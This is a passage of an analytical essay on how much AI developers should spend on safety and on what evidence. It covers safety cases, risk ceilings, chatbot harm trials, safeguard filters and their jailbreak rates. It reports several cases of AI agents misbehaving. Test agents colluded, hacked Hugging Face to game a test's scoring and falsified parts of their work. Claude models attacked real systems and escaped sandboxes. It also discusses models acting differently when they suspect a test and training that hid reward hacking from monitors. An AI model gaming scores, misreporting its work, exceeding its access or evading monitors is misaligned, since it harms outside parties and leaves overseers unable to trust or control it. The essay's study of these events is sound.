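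The laboratory trial also has to be fairly large. To be 95% confident that people using the model have less than a 1% chance of success, the developer needs to test about 300 of them and see none succeed.

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several ways to argue that a more powerful system is safe. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, but this becomes less plausible as its abilities improve. The developer then has to argue either that its controls would contain a model that tried to do harm or that the model can be trusted not to try. That trust is especially hard to justify if models behave differently when they recognise a test.

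*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, concludes that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot prove that their models will stay within red lines. Engineers cannot trace why a model gives a particular answer, and people constantly search for prompts that defeat its safeguards. The post argues that developers should in that case build AI differently, and that regulators should base the standard on what people need to be protected, even if no developer yet knows how to meet it.

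A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. A developer could easily make the same assumption about a popular chatbot.

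### What other industries have to show, and what it costs

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any failure that would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which it interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. According to its guidance, serious accidents once happened about once in a million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than that. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance among them, which gives one in a billion for each. Showing that a design meets such standards takes a lot of work. The FAA said its staff spent 200,000 hours certifying the Boeing 787, equivalent to more than 100 people working for a year, and Boeing's engineers had to produce the evidence that the FAA reviewed.

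Drug companies must show in trials that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median pivotal trial, the kind that regulators rely on most for approval, cost $19 million. Olivier Wouters and colleagues (2020) put the average cost of the whole path to approval at $1.3 billion per new medicine, including the cost of capital and of the many candidates that fail.

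British safety law combines a ceiling on risk with a test of cost. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel wall, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, sets no fixed ratio for this test, but its guidance for nuclear sites starts from a factor of two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. The regulator normally considers an activity intolerable, whatever its benefits, if it exposes a member of the public to an annual risk of death above one in 10,000.

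This rule can require more than Judge Hand's test. In the earlier suicide example, staff review of flagged conversations cost $200 million and prevented $30 million of harm, so Hand's test did not require it. The review would be compulsory with a factor of ten, because the developer would have to spend up to $300 million, but not with a factor of two. Even British safety spending has limits. In 1994 British Rail estimated that a system to stop trains from passing red signals would cost about £14 million for each death prevented. Ministers decided against installing it nationwide, and the railways later adopted a cheaper system.

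### Where the comparison with AI fails

Leading AI developers could afford to spend this much on proof. The $1.3 billion for an average new medicine is less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in an average month in the first half of 2026. But no developer can yet obtain equally convincing evidence about AI.

Aircraft makers calculate a one-in-a-billion failure rate from the parts, because showing it by flying would take 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for about 1,000 years without a failure. If two independent systems each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in 10 billion. A developer that uses a second copy of a model to check the first cannot multiply the chances like this, because both copies may make the same mistake.

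Aviation regulators ask software makers to trace each safety requirement to particular code and tests, not to estimate a probability of failure. Nobody can trace requirements this way for a model's weights, because they come from training and no engineer wrote them.

A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes how some scientists feared before the first nuclear test in 1945 that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead with the test. The precedent supports calculating the risk first, but those scientists had well-tested physics, while AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a model will behave after more training.

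Drug approval is also a poor model for approving general-purpose AI. A regulator approves an unchanging molecule for specific diseases at a specific dose. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, and its developer may update it several times before one drug trial would finish. Each safety case would therefore need an expiry date, or a rule about which changes require a new safety case.

### A ceiling of 1% a month

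Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, however good the evidence is. Russell would accept an annual chance of about one in 100 million of losing control of superintelligent AI, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report. He proposed this in reply to Dario Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. He objected that slowing down gives safety researchers more time but does not make the developer wait until their work is finished. An aircraft maker, by contrast, has to wait until its aircraft passes its tests, even if that takes more than a year.

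Koch describes in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* how Russell arrives at such a low figure. People accept about a one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown, and extinction would be much worse. Some AI executives put the risk of extinction closer to one in ten. Spread over ten years, that is about a 1% annual risk of death for every person alive, which is a million times Russell's ceiling and 100 times the British limit for the public.

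The AI Futures Project illustrates its own proposal with a much looser ceiling, an average of roughly 1% per company per month for the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would enforce a limit on the weighted average of their estimates. The project's example covers the same 18 months that Gan modelled, from automated coding to AI that outperforms the best experts. It involves three companies, which makes 54 company-months:

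chance of a takeover = 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

The table shows the total for other monthly risks, assuming that each company takes the same risk every month.

| Risk per company per month | Total risk over 18 months with three companies |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 75% |
| 1% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% |

The first row matches the risk without a ceiling, the 75% that Gan took from this example, so the ceiling would remove a little under half of the risk. But a monthly limit doesn't cap the total risk. If the same progress took 30 months and each company still ran a 1% risk every month, the total would reach 60%.

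The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the aviation limit. It proposes the figure anyway because it wants a target the United States could meet alone while staying ahead of China, and it would adjust the limit depending on what China did. It also doubts that companies would find even 1% easy to meet. For example, they would need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and assessors would have to believe that managers would follow those plans.

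A risk ceiling also rewards precautions that a compute floor does not count. A company that caught a model trying to pass its goals on to its successor could lower its assessed risk by shutting that model down. But the assessors would have to quantify dangers that nobody has measured, under pressure from companies with billions of dollars at stake. METR's existing report on the risks at leading developers gives no probabilities. The 1% ceiling is best understood as a way to reduce a danger that its proposers think the United States cannot avoid on its own, and it would not satisfy someone who wants proof that the risk is acceptable.

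### Gradual release as safety work

The main reply to this view is that some faults appear only when the public uses a model, so a developer that waits for complete proof will never get it. OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models in stages and learning from each stage. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022), the company said it had worried about political disinformation before releasing GPT-3, but then found people using the model to advertise dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies.

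Gradual release is more likely than testing beforehand to reveal a rare fault. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have only a 1% chance of seeing it. A limited release with 5 million conversations would produce about five cases, and the developer could correct the fault before offering the model to a billion people.

Drug companies also test in stages, from a few dozen volunteers to thousands of patients, and they watch for side effects after approval. Approval trials can miss serious side effects. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after US approval, when a further trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

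Gradual release works only if someone notices the fault in time and the developer can still undo the damage. Both were true of ChatGPT's flattery. They may not be true of a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because a person in the first small group of users could succeed. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Gradual release therefore suits reversible faults in ordinary use, but when one bad release could cause permanent harm, the developer needs evidence of acceptable risk before releasing the model.

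### The cost of waiting

Economists studying AI's uncertain harms reach opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that adoption should start slowly and speed up as people grow more confident that the technology is safe. In their model, people learn about the danger over time, and businesses that have adopted the technology may be unable to abandon it after a disaster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

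Joshua Gans replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) that people may learn about harm mainly by using AI. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, and the argument for it is stronger if people can stop using the technology when something goes wrong.

Suppose, for example, that a fault becomes visible after a million uses. That takes 100 days at 10,000 uses a day and ten days at 100,000. The same number of uses carry the risk either way, so the faster release brings the benefits and the correction sooner without adding harm. But if investigators need another 30 days to trace the harm to the model, the slow release reaches 1.3 million uses before the correction and the fast one reaches 4 million. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for harms that people quickly notice and connect to the model, and Acemoglu and Lensman's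 is strongest for harms that take longer to recognise or cannot be reversed.

Waiting also deprives people of whatever the model would have done for them. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $3 billion a year, and three more months of safety work would cut the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack from 10% to 0.5%. The delay loses $750 million of benefits and prevents $950 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile even on an ordinary cost–benefit test. If the chance had started at 5%, the delay would prevent only $450 million of expected harm, and immediate release would be better on that test, but someone who considers a 5% chance unacceptable would still wait.

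The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could do far more harm, and they acknowledge that it would give up beneficial AI abilities and hurt industry and financial markets. About 60 million people die each year, so if more advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. A 0.0075% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today has the same expected death toll. On these assumptions, a year's delay saves lives overall if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.0075 percentage points. Someone who believes the risk is 10% could reasonably expect a year of safety research to achieve that, but if the research makes no progress, the delay would lead to deaths without reducing the risk.

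## How much harm widely used models cause

Whether a delay or an extra safeguard is worthwhile depends on how much harm models would do without it. The harms fall into three classes, and researchers can collect different evidence about each.

| Class of risk | Example | Evidence that can exist | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and small | A chatbot makes its users slightly lonelier | Randomised trials with hundreds or thousands of people | Effects over many years |
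| Rare and severe | A user in crisis gets a reply that makes things worse | Incident reports, court cases, counts of risky conversations | How often the harm would have happened anyway |
| Catastrophic and without precedent | A model helps someone start a pandemic | Tests of what models can do, laboratory trials, expert judgement | A measured probability |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which models change quickly but good evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may choose measures that don't work if they act early, or may act too late if they wait. The report also warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The dilemma is mildest for small, frequent harms, because a trial can measure some of them within a month.

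### A small share of a very large number

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so:

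0.15% × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week

OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, and signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Some people appear in more than one group. If it has not changed, a share of 0.15% would be 1.8 million people a week among the 1.2 billion users of December 2026. At a start-up with 10,000 users, the same share would be about 15 people, few enough for its staff to read all their conversations.

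Most of these people would be at risk even without ChatGPT. In the US government's 2023 survey on drug use and health, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many such people.

The estimate also contains errors, because OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. Suppose 1,000 in every million users are planning suicide. A detector that finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 700 of the other 999,000 would report 1,500 people, or 0.15%. Nearly half of those would not be planning suicide, and the detector would miss 200 people who were.

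Counting harm would require knowing which replies made things worse. OpenAI tested its model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and an automated grader judged that 91% of the replies met the company's standards. Even if 1.2 million people each received only one reply a week, a 9% failure rate would mean 108,000 poor replies a week. But OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the real failure rate is probably much lower. A reply can also fall short of the standard without hurting anyone. Clinicians who rated replies on mental health agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

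OpenAI's estimate does not even show whether ChatGPT does these people more harm than good. Suppose its replies cause one in 100,000 of the 1.2 million to die each week, or about 620 people a year. The estimate is consistent with that, but also with the replies saving two in 100,000 each week as well, in which case ChatGPT would prevent about 620 more deaths a year than it causes.

The estimate most strongly supports the view that developers owe reasonable care, because a company that has counted the people at risk can hardly call an injury to one of them unforeseeable. The estimate is also useful for the cost–benefit view, which depends on how many people a safeguard could protect.

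### What trials of chatbots have found

*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that few studies have compared people who use chatbots with similar people who don't. The largest such experiment is Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026). They asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026) reports that the 12,365 participants were all French adults and that those talking to AI generally enjoyed it.

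Most people don't use ChatGPT this way. In an analysis of 1.1 million conversations, only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. The study blocked AI assistants for two weeks for about half of them and for one day for the rest.

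The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also met more people in person, and some asked friends or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have put to an AI. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks later among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. But the break had no significant effect on mood, wider well-being or working time.

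The participants knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers. They had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the experiment left out people who would have wanted more money. Its results may not hold for the people who depend most on ChatGPT.

How a developer designs a chatbot also affects its users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Users of the warmer versions still felt sadder when conversations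 ended. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to users' psychological or social health.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial in which people who used a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social contacts than people who used a neutral one. In a separate test, 500 people tried unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. These results agree with Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery and are further evidence against the view that the market rewards safety enough.

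Some of the harm may come from chatbots replacing contact with other people. In a randomised study of 296 new university students, those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student for two weeks became less lonely, while chatting with a supportive AI "friend" reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026).

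Chatbots can also help. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises a pooled analysis of 18 studies with 3,477 people, in which mental health chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.26 standard deviations and symptoms of anxiety by 0.19. Those effects are larger than the change in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues measured, although the outcomes differ. The studies date from 2016 to 2024 and tested tools for treating mental health problems, so they show what careful design can achieve but don't measure how ChatGPT affects the average user.

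Studies that only compare heavy and light users are harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may simply talk to it more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a year-long study of over 2,000 adults, found some support for both explanations. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Chatbot use also predicted later loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection.

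None of these trials can measure the rare, severe harms alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI. At a typical rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, researchers would expect about 0.05 suicides among 6,000 people (roughly half the French sample) in four weeks. Even if chatbots doubled the rate, a trial of that size would probably record no suicides.

On average, the psychological harm from everyday use appears real but small. It makes a clearer case for inexpensive changes, such as training a model to flatter less, than for a large increase in the safety budget.

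### AI agents that attacked real systems

The best-documented harm to outsiders in 2026 came from tests inside AI companies, not from public use. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

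OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents tried to get a passing score anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test calculated its scores. In about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of what they did. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools that were often unreliable, so some of their figures are approximate.

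OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents took a limited amount of private data and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI already monitored many training runs, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

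Anthropic then checked its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. The four incidents involved four models and seven test runs. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the tests connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

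At first Anthropic thought the models had mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but when researchers reran the test from earlier points, it usually carried on. The company found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of behaviour this serious.

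The rate of such incidents depends heavily on which tests one counts. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven bad runs, or one in 69 million, but in most of those transcripts the model had little opportunity to attack anything. The first three incidents, with six runs, came from a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the models might have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 23,500.

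Both figures come from tests that asked models to carry out cyberattacks and left out safeguards that customers' versions have, so they don't measure the risk from a public release. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this kind of test more than 100-fold.

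At ChatGPT's scale, however, a 100-fold reduction can still leave many incidents. Suppose an agent attacks an outside system in one of every 1,000 difficult security tasks without those protections, and in one of every 100,000 with them. With the protections, a million such tasks a week would still produce ten attacks. An open-weight model of similar ability would also lack the protections, and OpenAI expects such models soon.

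These cases support the argument for requiring proof of acceptable risk, especially before companies test powerful models internally. They also support the reasonable care view, because better isolation and monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere could have prevented or shortened the attacks. They give less support to the market view, because Hugging Face could not have avoided the attack by choosing a different chatbot.

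### Whether models help beginners in a biology laboratory

The best public evidence about biological weapons comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

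Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and usually got further through the steps of each task. But they struggled to get accurate answers on harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial could not rule out that the models helped, because so few people finished that it had an almost two-in-three chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They warn against treating this as the worst case, because models and users' skills are improving. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory,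 which would be obstacles for a real attacker.

Developers rate their newer models as more dangerous. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for new kinds of weapons. OpenAI says its Astra models may have "critical" cyberattack capabilities, the higher of the two levels in its policy. These ratings come from the companies' own tests and judgement and are partly precautionary.

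For models from mid-2025, the trial supports the view that public institutions should do much of the safety work. Beginners with AI were not clearly more dangerous than beginners with a search engine, so measures that stop both, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, would prevent more harm than a filter on the model. The trial is not enough for someone who wants proof of safety before release, because it does not rule out a large increase in risk and newer models are more capable than the ones it tested.

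### Disasters that have not happened

No known AI catastrophe occurred in the four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but this is weak evidence of safety. With a 10% annual risk of catastrophe, the chance of four years without one would still be 66% (0.9⁴), and even with a 50% annual risk it would be 6%. This calculation also assumes constant risk, but models in 2026 can do far more than those in 2022.

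Researchers can study parts of a possible catastrophe, such as whether a model can find software flaws or tries to avoid monitoring. They can then combine these findings to estimate the overall risk, as in a safety case, but some of the numbers will be judgements. This makes catastrophes the hardest class of risk for the cost–benefit approach and gives some support to investing a fixed share in safety, which does not depend on a probability.

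### What users gain

Economists can value a free product by asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). American users wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month, which comes to roughly $97 billion a year for about 82 million users. The worldwide figure for 2026 is probably much higher, since more than a billion people now use these models.

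In a 2023 trial with 453 professionals, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time people took on short writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%.

At $10 million per death prevented, a benefit of $97 billion a year is equivalent to preventing 9,700 deaths a year. Everyday harms would have to be very large to outweigh that, and the trials give no sign that they are. These figures favour keeping today's chatbots available and suggest that long delays would forgo a large benefit. But a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people would cancel out the whole benefit, because it amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year.

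The $97 billion may also be too high as a measure of how much better off users are. People judge a chatbot's worth to them by what they notice, and participants in several of these trials enjoyed or preferred the chatbots that left them worse off. The figure also excludes losses to people who never use AI.

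## Whether more spending makes models safer

Even a well-measured harm justifies more safety spending only if the spending would reduce that harm. Since 2025, several developers have published before-and-after results for particular safety measures. Some of the improvements are large, but few developers have said what the measures cost.

### Filters on questions and answers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which cover the filters, known as classifiers, meant to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its automated tests in early 2025, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against an unprotected model and 4.4% of the time against a protected one. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the protection added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer users. The protected model also refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of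 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19.

Nearly a quarter more compute is a lot for a popular product, so Anthropic looked for a design that needed less. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions by paying people to attack them. The researchers counted a serious flaw whenever an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

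| Version | Compute used by the filter (earlier design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, which checks questions and answers separately | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap check, then a careful one if needed | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
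| Final version | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Having a classifier read questions and answers together halved the rate of flaws but cost 50% more. Later versions kept that gain at a lower cost. In the final version, the first check costs almost nothing because it reuses calculations the main model made while writing its answer. Only about 5.5% of conversations go on to a full classifier.

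If the earlier version of the filter still added 23.7% to the compute for answering users, the final version adds about 0.8%. For a developer that spends $5 billion a year on answering users, the filter's cost falls from about $1.2 billion to about $40 million a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the earlier version has to prevent about 120 deaths a year to be worth its cost, and the final version about four. For a rare disaster with an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, the final version would be worth its cost if it removed a twentieth of the risk, while the earlier version would not have been even if it removed all of it.

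The evidence that the final version is harder to defeat is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. If it had the same rate of flaws as the earlier design, testers would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also got past the third version completely, with substantial effort. The published costs leave out salaries and testing. But the final version's 1,736 hours of testing would have cost less than $1 million even at $500 an hour, which is small compared with the savings on compute.

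### The attacker's costs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how much work it takes to defeat a model's safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the institute's experts took minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours, about 40 times as long, for a model of a later generation.

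If an expert costs $150 an hour, and the time they need for an attack rose from ten minutes to just under seven hours, the price of an attack would rise from $25 to about $1,000. That would put off someone acting on impulse, but not a group that can already pay for a laboratory. An expert can also share a working attack with many other people, who can use it for free until the developer blocks it.

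The UK AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that protection varies substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse. Extra spending probably achieves most at the developers with the weakest protection, because they can copy methods that others have already tested. But the 40-fold increase measures attackers' time and doesn't show how much the developer spent to achieve it.

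### Leaving hacking material out of the training data

Filters like these can't protect an open-weight model, so the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less able to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had learned to hack, without being deliberately trained to, from security material in its general training data and from security tasks in a later stage of training. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

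Moonshot then tested whether the model could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, giving it three attempts at each. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Without the removal, the new training would have raised the hacking score by 57 points, and the removal reduced that gain by about a sixth.

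The effect on real attacks could be smaller still. Moonshot reports that a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so an attacker who found Kimi too weak could download that one instead. Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid advancing the most sophisticated hacking abilities with an open-weight release, and it says Kimi remains behind the best closed models.

Moonshot did not publish what the filtering cost. Deleting data can save compute, but someone has to find the right data to delete, and training a second version for comparison takes more compute. The released model scored 65.7% on a demanding coding test, just below Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, which suggests it is still good at coding. But without a coding score for the unfiltered version, nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much usefulness the released model lost.

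### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

A developer can also train a model to behave better when it has the chance to break rules. Anthropic tested this by giving its models a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to keep a model away from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The figure for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model is also better at finding software flaws, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from weaker abilities. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic also cheat far less than earlier ones on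 complex tasks.

These results don't include the cost of the safety work. The two Claude models also differ in many ways, so the sandbox figures don't separate the effect of extra safety training from that of Anthropic's other changes.

The models may also have become better at noticing tests. Anthropic looked for cases where a model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, using tools that read the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In a UK AI Security Institute test, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

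The effect on the sandbox result could be small or very large. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never breaks out when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in 43% of the scenarios, a measured rate of 3.1% would mean it broke out in 5.4% of the others, which is still far below 39%. If it suspected a test in 96%, it would have broken out in 78% of the others, which is worse than Mythos 5.

These are extreme cases, because a model may behave well for other reasons too. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, as it did when Anthropic's models broke into real systems that they treated as simulated. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness improves or worsens the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as a limit of its assessment, that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

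More money could help, for example by funding more realistic tests or experiments that suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested and check whether it acts differently. Spending the same money on more of the existing tests would mostly produce more results that are hard to interpret.

### A penalty that hid the problem

Safety work can also make a problem harder to see. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any product. A penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts, such as cheating its way to a high score, had accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model:

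| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the answers | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer that read only the reasoning would have concluded that the training was working well. If shortcuts really rose by 26%, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 112 out of every 1,000 shortcuts at the start to 459 out of 1,260 later. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring system, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

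Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that this danger is built into current training methods. Suppose a model earns 10 points for finishing a task and loses 20 whenever a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. It finishes 20% of tasks if it keeps the rules and 90% if it breaks them:

- Keeping the rules earns an average of 2 points.
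- Breaking them earns 9 − 20 × 0.5 = −1 point if the monitor catches half of the violations.
- Breaking them earns 9 − 20 × 0.2 = 5 points if the monitor catches only a fifth.

Training favours obedience as long as the monitor catches more than 35% of violations. If the model gets good enough at avoiding the monitor to push the catch rate below that, further training favours breaking the rules, and the developer is paying to make its model less safe. A better monitor raises the catch rate again, but Baum expects this to become a contest in which even one loss might be unacceptable for the developer. Separate training in good behaviour may not help enough, because a model that can tell it from ordinary tasks could learn to follow the rules only during that training.

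Baum's argument describes what can happen under certain rewards, and the sandbox results suggest it does not always happen. Still, the argument is a reason to spend part of any safety budget on checks that are not used in training, because a model will have had no practice at getting past them.

### AI agents as safety researchers

Developers may soon be able to buy much more safety research for the same money by having AI do it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten common failures in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel through the same cycle:

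1. Read the earlier research and the results so far.
2. Propose a training method.
3. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
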